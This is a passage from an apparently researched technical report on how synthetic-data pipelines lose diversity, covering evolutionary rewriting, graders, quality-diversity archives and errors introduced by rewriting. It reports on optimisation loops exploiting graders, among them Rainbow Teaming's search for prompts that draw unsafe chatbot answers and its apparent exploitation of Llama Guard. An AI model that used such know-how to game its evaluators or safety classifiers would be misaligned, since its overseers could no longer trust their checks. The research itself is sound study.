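- **Tag coverage** is the number of distinct labels, such as topics or skills, that people or a model assign to the samples. It can capture those differences, but only as well as the tagger does.
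- **Surviving lineages** are the seeds that still have descendants. Counting them requires a record of each sample's parent, and the count does not show how much the descendants differ.

In an invented example, a pipeline starts with four seeds: "Explain how to bake bread", "Explain how to prune roses", "Explain how to change tires" and "Explain how to file taxes". A few rounds later, all four of its samples descend from the first seed: "Write a poem about bread", "Price forty loaves of rye", "Translate this baguette recipe literally" and "Debug my bread oven timer".

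| Measure | Seeds | Later samples | Apparent diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap in two-word sequences | 50% | 0% | Rises |
| Distinct tasks | 1 | 4 | Rises |
| Distinct topics | 4 | 1 | Falls |
| Distinct tags, tasks and topics together | 5 | 5 | Stays the same |
| Surviving lineages | 4 | 1 | Falls |

Even diversity measures based on the same embeddings can give opposite results. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics. Metaphors about time were the least diverse of the 12 by the average distance between one model's responses, but the most diverse by one measure of how many directions the responses varied in. The responses were close together but differed slightly in many directions.

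### The generator's habits

Language models are bad at varying their output on request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when instruction-tuned models were asked to choose among options with equal probability, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, helps little in the worst cases, where the model's preferred option was over a million times more likely than the alternative at a temperature of 1 and would still be about 1,100 times more likely at 2. A pipeline that needs random topics should therefore have a program draw them, as Evol-Instruct does for its rewriting prompts.

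Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, so using several generators may add less variety than a team expects.

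These figures overstate the repetition. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference, but answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. Neither study has comparable human answers to show how much of it is unusual.

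The metaphors about time illustrate that repetition. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, appeared in 18.4%. Many of the rarer ideas came from responses that listed several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased embedding spread, so a pipeline can recover some variety without retraining its generator.

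A stronger generator does not necessarily produce more useful variety. *Tag-Evol* ran Evol-Instruct on math problems with two generators from the same family and had the larger one write all the answers. A model trained on the smaller generator's problems scored 68.3% on GSM8K, while one trained on the larger generator's problems scored 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller generator's uncertainty made its rewrites more diverse, but did not test this.

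### The grader's taste

A grader can turn a slight majority preference into a dataset with only one style. Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain explanation and 40% prefer one built on an analogy. If the grader always picks the plain version, the dataset will contain no analogies.

One source of such preferences is typicality bias, the tendency of human annotators to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names it as a reason models lose diversity when developers train them on human preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences could learn the same bias.

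Jiang and colleagues tested how well graders handle differences in taste. They collected 31,250 human judgments of model answers, with 25 people judging each example. Language models, reward models and LLM judges agreed less with the human ratings when annotators' preferences diverged, even though the answers were of comparable overall quality. Graders are therefore less reliable where selection should keep several kinds of answer. This does not directly prove that they undervalue unusual answers, because an answer can divide opinion without being unusual.

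A grader can also favor some subjects over others. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 samples in Alpaca from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They identified code examples by searching for the names of programming languages. The filter removed 88.2% of these, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82.3% of the whole dataset. The difference is too large to be chance, and it reduced the share of code in the data from 1.4% to 0.9%.

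It is less clear whether this hurt coding. On a test set divided into 29 skills, the model trained on the filtered data matched or beat the one trained on all of Alpaca in 22 skills, but showed no advantage in the other seven, which included code generation. Chen and colleagues blame the missing code examples, but their benchmark results in the table do not support this explanation. The table compares models with 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on the filtered data, the full dataset, and a random sample the same size as the filtered data. HumanEval tests coding, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

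| Benchmark and model size | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 7 billion | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| HumanEval, 13 billion | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |
| MMLU, 13 billion | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so every difference in its two rows is about one problem or less. The filter reduced the number of code examples, but there is no good evidence that this made the model worse at coding. To find out, someone would have to restore the missing examples and train again.

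The random sample also helps explain the lower MMLU scores, which would otherwise make the filter look harmful. Cutting the data at random lowered the score by 3.93 points for the smaller model and 2.91 for the larger one. Choosing the samples with ChatGPT recovered 1.85 and 1.14 of those points. The models lost knowledge because they saw less data, and the grader's choices reduced the loss.

### Descent from few ancestors

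Lineages die out fastest when children inherit their parents' scores exactly. Suppose a pipeline starts with 1,000 seeds, keeps the top tenth of families each round, and lets the survivors multiply until there are 1,000 samples again. After one round 100 families remain, after two rounds 10 remain, and after three rounds all 1,000 samples descend from a single seed.

At the other extreme, a child's score is independent of its parent's. The same pipeline keeps the 100 highest-scoring samples each round, and each has ten children. The first round again leaves 100 families. In the second, each family has ten members, each with a 10% chance of surviving, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. About 65 families remain after two rounds and 49 after three. Chance alone would eventually reduce these to one as well, but that would take more than 200 rounds on average.

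Real pipelines fall between these extremes, because a rewritten instruction keeps some of its parent's strengths and weaknesses, while the grader's random errors are not inherited. Most pipelines also filter far less strictly. If a filter removes a tenth of families per round, 729 of 1,000 remain after three rounds, even with perfect inheritance. Evol-Instruct loses no families because its lineages do not compete. Crossover, as in Genetic Instruct, also slows the loss, because one new question can continue three lineages.

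Having few surviving lineages is therefore a warning sign mainly for pipelines that breed from a small share of top scorers over many rounds. Even in those pipelines, it does not necessarily mean that topics have disappeared, because mutation can move a lineage into new topics.

### Mutation in one direction

Repeated mutation can make instructions longer without making them cover more ground. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Evol-Instruct started with a request to reverse a string and, over three rounds, added requests for an explanation of the algorithm, an analysis of its running time and a discussion of how the string's length affects performance. Auto Evol-Instruct instead added conditions until the request applied only to strings of more than five letters that include more than two vowels and contain "abc". If every programming seed gets the same treatment, the dataset fills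 up with running-time questions or instructions with many conditions.

Tag-Evol tries to prevent this by giving each rewrite different material. A model labels the seeds with specific tags, such as "form processing" or "letters and numbers", and the tags are collected in a pool. For each rewrite, the program draws a batch of tags from the pool, and the generator picks a set number that suit the instruction and works them in. To make harder instructions, the program raises that number. All rewrites start from the original seeds, so no lineage can die out.

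To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o tag 50 samples from each round.

| Method | Distinct tags, seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Tags per sample, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 45 | 61 | 66 | 62 | 2.44 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 45 | 51 | 69 | 71 | 2.89 |
| Tag-Evol | 45 | 60 | 69 | 103 | 3.28 |

By this measure, none of the methods narrowed the data over three rounds. But coverage tends to rise as instructions get more complicated, because each sample then has more tags. The seeds averaged 2.12 tags each, and 42% of their 106 tags were distinct. In the third round, the distinct share was 51% for Evol-Instruct, 49% for Auto Evol-Instruct and 63% for Tag-Evol. Most of Tag-Evol's advantage therefore remains after allowing for the extra tags, though a test that counts tags favors a method that inserts them.

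Tag-Evol's data also trained better models. Llama 3 8B trained on it averaged 50.4 over seven benchmark scores, compared with 48.0 for Auto Evol-Instruct and 47.4 for Evol-Instruct. Tag-Evol's instructions were both harder and more varied, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from diversity.

*Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes diversity part of the selection rule. It starts with 5,000 code snippets from GitHub and grows a tree of programming instructions from each one, with up to three branches per instruction and three rounds. An instruction's score is the sum of a language model's rating of how challenging it is, from 1 to 10, and its distance, measured with an embedding model, from the closest of the most challenging instructions in the other trees. Only the top scorers continue, and only if they score at least as well as their parents. A final filter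 removes instructions that are too similar to others from the same tree and round.

Luo and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on about 75,000 of these instructions and on data from two older methods that used the same seeds. On HumanEval-Plus, a version of HumanEval with many more test cases, the model scored 80.5% with Tree-of-Evolution and 77.4% with the code version of Evol-Instruct. On a second benchmark, the scores were 69.8% and 64.8%. As they loosened the similarity filter to admit more samples, the HumanEval-Plus score rose to 81.7% and then fell to 76.8%. They suggest that it fell because the extra samples were too similar. Scores on the second benchmark did not follow this pattern, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

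The distance bonus does not stop the loop from exploiting its grader. An instruction that the grader wrongly rates as very challenging can still be selected, and the bonus makes this more likely if the instruction is also strange.

### Repeated training on selected samples

Narrowing can continue across generations of models if developers train each new model on selected output from the last one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple version of this loop. The current model produces K samples. A person or grader picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the sample's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picked samples perfectly.

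They prove that in each round

new mean ≥ old mean + (K − 1)/K × variance/maximum,

where the mean, variance and maximum all refer to eʳ. As long as the samples differ in reward, the mean must rise. But it cannot rise above the maximum, so the variance must shrink toward zero. When K is large and one kind of sample earns one point more than another, the ratio between them grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each round.

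Selection is certain to remove variance in reward, but it can leave other variety intact. If some samples have the maximum reward from the start, the loop converges to exactly those samples in their original proportions. With a pass/fail grader that is always right, the loop would remove every bad sample and leave the good ones as varied as before. With a grader that ranks samples on a fine scale, it would leave only the few at the very top. Coarse scores therefore preserve more variety but give less information about quality.

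The proof assumes a fixed grader, perfect learning and no new material. The same mathematics would apply to an evolutionary pipeline with perfect inheritance, but in practice mutation adds variety every round, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than an inevitable outcome.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on images from ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and trained on them. When the reward was an image classifier's probability for "airplane", the model came to produce almost only airplanes, as expected. In a second experiment, closer to what might go wrong in a data pipeline, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward wasn't meant to favor any class, but the mix of classes still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

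Mixing in real images, with twice the weight of the generated ones, kept the classes roughly even while the average reward still rose. The theory also guarantees that the model stays close to the real data, but only if the share of real data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of samples the grader picks from. Few synthetic datasets could meet this threshold, which is 75% for four samples and 90% for ten.

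Using several graders that favor different outputs can also prevent collapse. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change the loop so that it draws one of several reward functions at random for each pick. They prove that under certain conditions the model settles on a mixture of what the rewards favor. In their image experiment, each reward favored one of the ten classes. The table gives their entropy figures as an effective number of classes, the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

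| Rewards | How often the loop uses each | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | 1.0 |
| Two | 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two | 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two | 50% each | 3.0 |
| Three | Equally often | 3.9 |
| Five | Equally often | 5.4 |

The minority reward made almost no difference with a 30–70 split. In a simpler simulation, variety also collapsed when the two rewards favored points that were close together. Falahati and colleagues also ran a text experiment with GPT-2 and two target lengths. The model's output lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

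For a data pipeline, this means that a panel of graders must disagree about what is best. But averaging their scores creates a single reward, so the original collapse result still applies. Using a different grader for each decision preserves more variety, but every grader's blind spots can then affect the data.

Collapse can also have causes other than the grader. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarizes research in which models lost diversity just by training on their own output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites work showing that selection by a verifier can prevent collapse even when the generator is imperfect. Researchers who track only the selected data could therefore blame the grader for a loss of diversity that would have been worse without it.

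### When a narrower dataset is better

Removing bad samples can reduce diversity and still improve a dataset. There are many more ways to get a calculation wrong than to get it right, so a filter that removes wrong answers may lower every measure of diversity. *AlpaGasus* supports this. When three people compared the two larger models on 160 prompts, they preferred the one trained on the filtered data 63 times and the one trained on all the data 33 times, with 64 ties. The strict threshold beat the full dataset on all four test sets, while a looser one, which kept about 39,000 samples, did so on only two.

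But a filter can also remove variety that the trained model needs. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality mostly helps with tasks like those in the training data, while diversity mostly helps with unfamiliar ones. They describe an experiment in which Bukharin and Zhao selected instruction data with the formula

α × quality + (1 − α) × diversity,

keeping the number of samples fixed. A high α gave better results overall. A low α gave worse results overall but better ones on the hardest instructions than selection for quality alone. Studies of image classifiers found a similar trade-off, with high-quality synthetic images helping on familiar test sets and diverse ones helping on new kinds of images.

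More diversity is not always useful, however. The survey also cites a study in which two common diversity measures did not predict performance on familiar chat tasks. Narrowing the data may do little harm to a model built for one specific purpose. It is a greater concern for a general assistant, because the team's usual benchmarks may not include the tasks on which the model gets worse.

Samples with lower scores can also be worth keeping. Luo and colleagues split their 75,000 instructions by score. Training on those that scored at least 10 gave 78.7% on HumanEval-Plus, training on the rest gave 76.8%, and training on both gave 80.5%. The combined set was larger, which may explain the gain, but the lower-scoring instructions were evidently still useful for training.

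A team can distinguish useful narrowing from harmful narrowing by measuring diversity among only the good samples, before and after selection. For the code examples in *AlpaGasus*, this would mean running the 633 that the filter removed and counting how many worked. If most were broken, removing them was justified, but if most worked, the filter discarded useful variety and a quota for each subject would have been better than a single threshold. Archives such as MAP-Elites apply a similar protection in every round of evolution.

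## Do archives that protect diversity help?

An archive keeps the best sample of each kind, so a grader that gives higher scores to one style or topic cannot eliminate the others. Experiments show that archives produce more varied text, at least in the respects they track. They protect less well against exploits, because the grader's scores still determine which sample of each kind is kept.

### The MAP-Elites algorithm

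Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, a widely used archive method, in 2015. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many good solutions that differ from one another. The designer first chooses the features that should vary, such as topic and difficulty, and divides each into categories or ranges. The combinations form a grid of cells, and each cell has room for one sample. After placing some initial samples, the program repeats four steps:

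1. It picks a parent at random from the filled cells.
2. It mutates the parent to create a new sample.
3. It measures the new sample's quality and features. The features determine the cell.
4. If the cell is empty, the new sample moves in. If not, it replaces the occupant only if its quality is higher.

Suppose a grid has two topics, cooking and taxes, and two levels of difficulty. A mutation turns an easy cooking question that scores 9 into a hard tax question that scores 6. If the current hard tax question scores 5, the new one replaces it. A single pool that kept only the four highest-scoring questions could have discarded the new question and kept four easy cooking questions instead.

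Children often land in a different cell from their parent, which helps the search. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used an archive to find prompts that make chatbots give unsafe answers, so that developers could train the chatbots to resist them. The method had a higher success rate than either a version that mutated prompts only within their own cells or one that wrote every prompt from scratch.

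Novelty search, an older method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, selects samples only for how much they differ from earlier ones. It has no quality score to exploit, but it also has nothing to keep bad samples out.

### Language models as writer, grader and sorter

MAP-Elites needs a program that measures quality and features, which are hard to measure in creative writing. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for this. In its method, QDAIF, the generator reads a few texts from the archive and writes a similar one. The grader then answers a yes-or-no question about the text's quality or relevance, and the probabilities it assigns to the two answers give a score between 0 and 1. A second question, such as whether an opinion is positive or negative, is scored the same way and determines the text's cell in the archive.

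The researchers tested QDAIF on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. They sorted the opinions from negative to positive, and the stories by genre (romance to horror), by ending (happy to tragic) or by both. The grids for a single feature had 20 cells, and the grid for both features had 100. Each method generated 2,000 texts in each of five runs with different random seeds.

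Bradley and colleagues compared the methods by adding up the best grader score in each cell. QDAIF significantly outperformed four simpler methods on this measure, but the scores came from the same grader that had guided the search. The researchers and some of their colleagues therefore also rated texts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them, and sorted each text into one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neutral. The human quality-diversity score is the sum of the average ratings for the three categories, divided by 15. A missing category counts as zero, and a perfect set scores 1.

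| Method | Examples shown to the generator | Human quality rating | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Three handwritten texts | 4.133 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompts | The same three in varying order | 3.500 | 0.696 |
| Random search | Drawn from all texts so far | 3.300 | 0.606 |
| Quality only | Drawn from the 100 top scorers | 3.533 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | Drawn from the archive | 3.900 | 0.772 |

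QDAIF did better than quality-only selection on both measures. The later texts from quality-only selection also tended to share phrases and writing styles. But each row of the table summarizes only 15 texts, five from each single-feature task. The advantage also came entirely from the stories. For opinions, people gave quality-only selection an average rating of 3.8 and QDAIF 3.2.

In human ratings, QDAIF scored lower than fixed prompts on quality and practically the same on quality-diversity. For every method, people rated the texts that the grader had scored highest in cells across the range, so the grader selected the fixed-prompt texts too. Unlike the fixed-prompt method, QDAIF also bred new texts from its top scorers. This breeding raised the grader's total but did not produce a set of texts that people rated clearly better.

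This evidence is not enough to dismiss the archive, for two reasons. Texts from fixed prompts sometimes contained whole passages copied from the handwritten examples, which may have improved their ratings. Also, five texts per task cannot show how many of the 20 cells a method filled, and an archive should have its greatest advantage in filling cells.

Bradley and colleagues also tried a form of novelty search, which added a text to the pool if its features differed enough from those of its 15 nearest neighbors. By the grader's measure, novelty search beat quality-only selection on the 100-cell grid, but QDAIF did better on most tasks. Requiring a minimum quality score of 0.8 improved novelty search only on that grid. Human raters did not evaluate these versions.

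### Signs of exploitation

Human ratings generally rose with the grader score, but were unrelated to it among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the generator had found phrasings that the grader overrated. Late in a run, many cells may hold texts that already score close to 1. A new text can then replace one of these only by a tiny difference in score, which doesn't indicate quality in this range.

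Runs that started without handwritten examples did much worse in human evaluation. Their average quality rating was 2.233, compared with 3.900 for runs with examples, and their quality-diversity score was 0.383, compared with 0.772. The grader's totals did not clearly separate the two groups. In the opinion task, every rated text from the run without examples contained fragments of the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece". A text rule like Evol-Instruct's could have removed these.

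Changing the mutation method may also help. Replacing one example in the prompt at a time, instead of all of them, raised the score without handwritten examples from 0.383 to 0.540. For opinions, this method reached 0.833, higher than either method with handwritten examples. Handwritten examples also didn't prevent every problem. One opinion from a run that used them kept repeating "I would rather eat scrambled eggs".

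The researchers also replaced the grader with an embedding model, which scored opinions by their similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts came to resemble that phrase. With handwritten examples and the usual mutation method, the human quality rating was 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the language-model grader. The embedding model also did worse in the other three comparisons, although each involved only five texts per method. A similarity score was evidently easier for the loop to exploit than a grader that answers a question about the text.

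### Selection pressure within a cell

Dividing candidates among cells reduces selection pressure only a little. Suppose that 2,000 candidates with normally distributed scores fall evenly into 20 cells. Each cell receives 100 candidates and keeps the best one, and these winners score on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A pipeline without an archive, also keeping 20 candidates, would take the top 1%, which average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The archive's winners are only 6% less extreme, so the grader's errors contribute almost as much to their scores.

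The table repeats the calculation for the sizes of grid in QDAIF's experiments, including a smaller one with poems.

| Candidates | Cells | Candidates per cell | Average winner in the archive | Average for the same share of a single pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 200 | 25 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.65 |

A finer grid lowers the pressure because fewer candidates compete for each cell, but in practice candidates do not spread evenly across cells. The winner of a cell with 500 candidates averages 3.04, while the winner of a cell with 10 averages 1.54. The quality-only method in QDAIF's experiments kept 100 of 2,000 texts, and the top 5% average 2.06. In the tasks with 20 cells, the archive therefore selected more strictly than the quality-only method.

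An archive also does little against an exploit that works on every kind of sample. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that adds 10 points to its score, so about two of 2,000 candidates have it. These will almost always be among the 20 survivors, with or without an archive.

Breeding can then carry the exploit from cell to cell. Suppose one of 20 cells holds a sample with the exploit, every child of such a sample inherits it and lands in a random cell, and samples with the exploit always beat those without it. On average, the exploit reaches every cell after about 142 new candidates. If only one child in ten inherits it, this takes about 1,420 candidates, still within a run of 2,000.

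If an exploit works on only one topic, an archive confines it to that topic but also protects it there, even if its samples would score too low to survive in a single pool. An archive can therefore collect a different exploit in each cell, while a single pool would keep only the strongest.

If a grader's scores vary between calls, a mediocre sample that once gets a very high score by luck keeps its cell until another sample beats that score. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, therefore periodically re-evaluate the samples in their archive. This corrects for lucky scores, but not for flaws that the grader consistently misses.

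### When the grader also assigns the cells

A grader that assigns texts to an archive's cells can misjudge diversity as well as quality. The grader's labels in QDAIF were fairly reliable. They matched a person's choice among the three broad categories 73% of the time, the same rate at which two people agreed with each other. When two people agreed on a category other than neutral, the grader's label matched theirs 95% of the time.

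Even a low error rate can fill a rare cell with the wrong kind of sample. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 candidates truly belong in a cell, and the grader puts all of them there along with 2% of the rest. The cell then receives 20 correct candidates and about 40 incorrect ones. If both groups score equally well, the winner is the wrong kind of sample two times out of three, and the archive still counts the cell as filled.

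Such mistakes occurred in Bradley and colleagues' poetry experiment. GPT-4 wrote the poems, rated them from 1 to 10, and labeled each with one of five genres and one of five tones. Several poems it labeled as hymns had five-line verses like those of limericks.

The archive still did well by GPT-4's own ratings. The best poems in its cells had a total score of 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for poems written independently and 99 for rewrites of a single poem. A later version told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, but it did no better than asking for new poems with a randomly chosen genre and tone, except with an older version of GPT-4. If the designers already know which categories they want, direct requests may provide the same variety without building on the outputs the grader rated highest.

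A similar problem can arise when a model decides whether a sample is new. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbors in the archive. The archive kept growing, but its semantic diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. According to the paper, the new entries were probably distinct ideas within a region the archive already covered. The number of entries was therefore a poor measure of how widely the system had searched.

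An archive also protects diversity only in the features that make up its grid. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected the interaction between the characters. In another test, runs that sorted stories only by genre or only by ending covered the combinations of genre and ending poorly. Adding the missing feature halfway through recovered most of the difference.

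### Pairwise comparison in Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues chose a judge that compares two responses, partly to limit exploitation. They argue that language models agree with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time, especially during optimization, when the search may exploit the score. They also chose it because a score with a fixed maximum can't identify better samples once one reaches that maximum.

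In their system, the program first chooses a cell, such as a type of risk combined with a style of attack, and the generator rewrites an existing prompt to fit. The system therefore doesn't need a classifier to place the new prompt, although a poor rewrite may not belong in the cell. The judge, Llama 2 70B, then compares the responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt and picks the more unsafe one. It judges each pair several times, in both orders, and the majority verdict determines the result.

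To test this choice, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the judge with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and kept whichever prompt received the higher probability of an unsafe response. This version was more successful than the one with pairwise comparison when measured by Llama Guard, but less successful when measured by GPT-4. The Llama Guard scores soon reached the maximum of 1, and the archive rarely changed after that. The researchers interpret the gap between the Llama Guard and GPT-4 results as a sign that the search had exploited Llama Guard.

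The test supports their judge, but it changed both the model and the question, so it does not isolate the effect of comparison. Llama Guard may simply be easier to exploit than Llama 2. A fairer test would have the same model score responses in one version and compare them in the other. Yin and colleagues' tests with invented citations also showed that comparison cannot remove a judge's consistent preference.

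### Archives for training data

More varied training data does not always produce a better model. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) evolved math problems from 7,500 seeds. One model wrote each problem with an answer, and a smaller model attempted it 16 times. Problems passed if the smaller model solved them in 10% to 90% of attempts, and the harder of these received higher quality scores. The simplest version mutated only the seeds. The archive version grouped problems by the skills they required and generated new problems from the hardest in each group.

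Each version generated 320,000 problems. After filtering, the archive version's data covered about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simplest version. But training on the archive version's data raised the smaller model's score on the MATH benchmark from 38% to only 44%, while training on the simplest version's data raised it to 47%.

Havrilla and colleagues suggest that the archive version had exploited the quality score. If a problem's stored answer is wrong, the smaller model rarely matches it, so the problem looks hard. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked a sample, harder problems were more likely to be invalid. Invalid problems could become parents and produce more invalid ones. The researchers tried to identify invalid parents by their children's scores, but valid parents' children had similar scores. Another explanation they offer is that the simplest version produced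 usable problems more consistently, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Selecting for diversity worked better after generation had finished. From a fixed pool of problems, the researchers chose a subset that was both hard and varied in skills. A model trained on 32,000 problems chosen this way scored 45.5% on MATH, close to the 47% from training on about 500,000 samples. On the harder AIME competition problems, a model trained on a subset chosen only for variety solved 25% within 96 attempts, compared with 19% for a random subset. An invalid problem can still get into such a subset, but no new problems are generated from it.

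Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, evolve math problems while a model trains on them. Their archive has eight settings, such as personal life and science. The score is

p(1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of giving the stored answer. It is highest for problems that the model solves half the time. The model itself rewrites the problems by changing the setting, adding an irrelevant sentence, or changing the mathematics and working out a new answer.

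With all three kinds of rewriting, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 88.0% to 94.1% on school-level problems and from 77.4% to 83.7% on a harder version. Its gain on MATH-500, from 68.0% to 69.6%, was within the margin of error. When the same system could only choose among the original problems, the score on the harder version fell to 64.2%, so the improvement there depended on the rewritten problems. The researchers did not test the rewriting without an archive, so the archive's own contribution is unknown.

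A program can check the model's answers against the stored ones, but the stored answers may be wrong. Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check the evolved problems. It judged 22% of them invalid when the untrained model changed only the setting, and 44% when that model used all three kinds of rewriting. With the trained models, the figures were 36% and 37%, respectively.

Training also reversed the relationship between score and validity. Before training, higher-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid, so the score worked as a filter, but afterward they were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues conjecture that a stronger model has more difficulty writing new problems that are both correct and challenging, so invalid problems make up more of what remains. The formula shows how this could happen. A valid problem that the model now solves 95% of the time scores 0.05,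 while an ambiguous one on which it gives the stored answer half the time scores 0.25. As the model improves, the score therefore increasingly favors problems that no amount of skill can solve reliably.

DéjàQ includes several countermeasures. It chooses heavily mutated problems less often as parents, regularly replaces a small share of the archive with original problems, and rejects rewrites that are too similar to their parents. It also lowers problems' scores over time and measures a problem's score again when the model trains on it. In a separate test without selection, the researchers rewrote 200 problems ten times in a row and found no significant rise in the share of invalid problems. Some chains ended early because of formatting errors, which may have made the later results look better.

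Archives have a clearer advantage when a program can check quality. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses an archive to preserve different ways of writing database queries. Before training, a model searches for several solutions to each question, and a program runs every query and keeps only those that return the correct result. A language model helps assign queries to cells but does not grade their quality. If two correct queries belong in the same cell, the archive keeps the shorter one. The model then trains on the archived queries alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

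After training, the model produced an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question in 128 attempts on the BIRD benchmark, compared with 6.2 for the strongest alternative training method. It answered 74.8% of questions correctly at least once, slightly more than the alternative's 73.7%. It also kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%. Moussa and colleagues counted strategies from the structure of the queries, not from the labels that guided the search, so labeling errors cannot explain the increase. However, none of the other methods trained on an archive, so some of the benefit may come from training on stored correct answers, regardless of how they were selected.

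Guo and colleagues also report a benefit for training data. Their archive sorts programs partly by features that code can measure, such as length and the use of loops or recursion. It covered 46.4% more of the possible variety than QDAIF, and fine-tuning on its contents raised accuracy by 8.3%.

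## Which errors get past the grader, and do they build up?

Any rewrite can break a sound instruction or lead to a wrong answer. A grader removes many of the faults it can detect, but the rest stay in the data. If the pipeline generates new examples from the ones that passed, those faults also carry over into later generations and accumulate.

### Five errors that rewriting creates

Suppose the seed is "A rectangle is 10 meters long and 5 meters wide. What is its area?" A generator trying to make it harder can go wrong in at least five ways. The cases of contradictory and missing information follow examples in *MathDebugger* (2025), which sorts errors in synthetic math problems into types. The other examples are invented.

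- Contradictory constraints: the rewrite adds that the perimeter is 50 meters, but with these sides it would be 30.
- Missing information: the rewrite gives only the ratio of the sides, 2 to 1, and still asks for the area.
- False premise: the rewrite asks why no rectangle with the same perimeter has a larger area. In fact, a square with sides of 7.5 meters has an area of 56.25 square meters, compared with 50.
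- No solution: the rewrite asks for the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 30 meters and an area of 60 square meters, which is more than any such rectangle can have.
- Fluent wrong answer: the rewrite asks how much the area grows if both sides grow by 10%. The question is sound, but the response explains that two increases of 10% make 20%. The correct figure is 21%.

Some of Evol-Instruct's rewriting prompts make particular errors more likely. The prompt for adding constraints can produce a contradiction, and the prompt for complicating the input can produce a question about a table that the generator never wrote. The method's elimination rules would usually not filter out either error.

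Contradictions can also be indirect. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes planting one by listing the facts in a sound word problem, deriving a conclusion from them, and inserting its opposite. The inserted statement contradicts something the problem only implies, so a grader has to work through the reasoning to find the fault.

A better answering model can't fix a broken instruction because, as *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) points out, a flawed question can't have a correct answer. A response that explains why the rectangle cannot exist would still be useful training data, but responses that ignore the flaw and give a number are harmful.

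### Drift after about three rounds

Some developers have seen instructions get worse as evolution continues. In *CyberPal.AI*, Levi, Alluouche and colleagues (2024) describe building cybersecurity training data at IBM. They used the open model Mixtral to rewrite instructions based on security documents, such as catalogs of known software weaknesses. Each new instruction was supposed to remain answerable from its document, but after about three rounds, Evol-Instruct tended to produce instructions that a language model could not answer, that had no basis in the document, or that strayed from the topic.

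Levi and colleagues responded by changing the mix of mutations. Early mutations mostly made existing instructions harder, but the probability of instead writing a new task from the same document, as Self-Instruct would, doubled every two rounds. A model also checked each new instruction and answer against the document, and only samples that passed could become parents. They found that the two changes together kept instructions closer to their documents.

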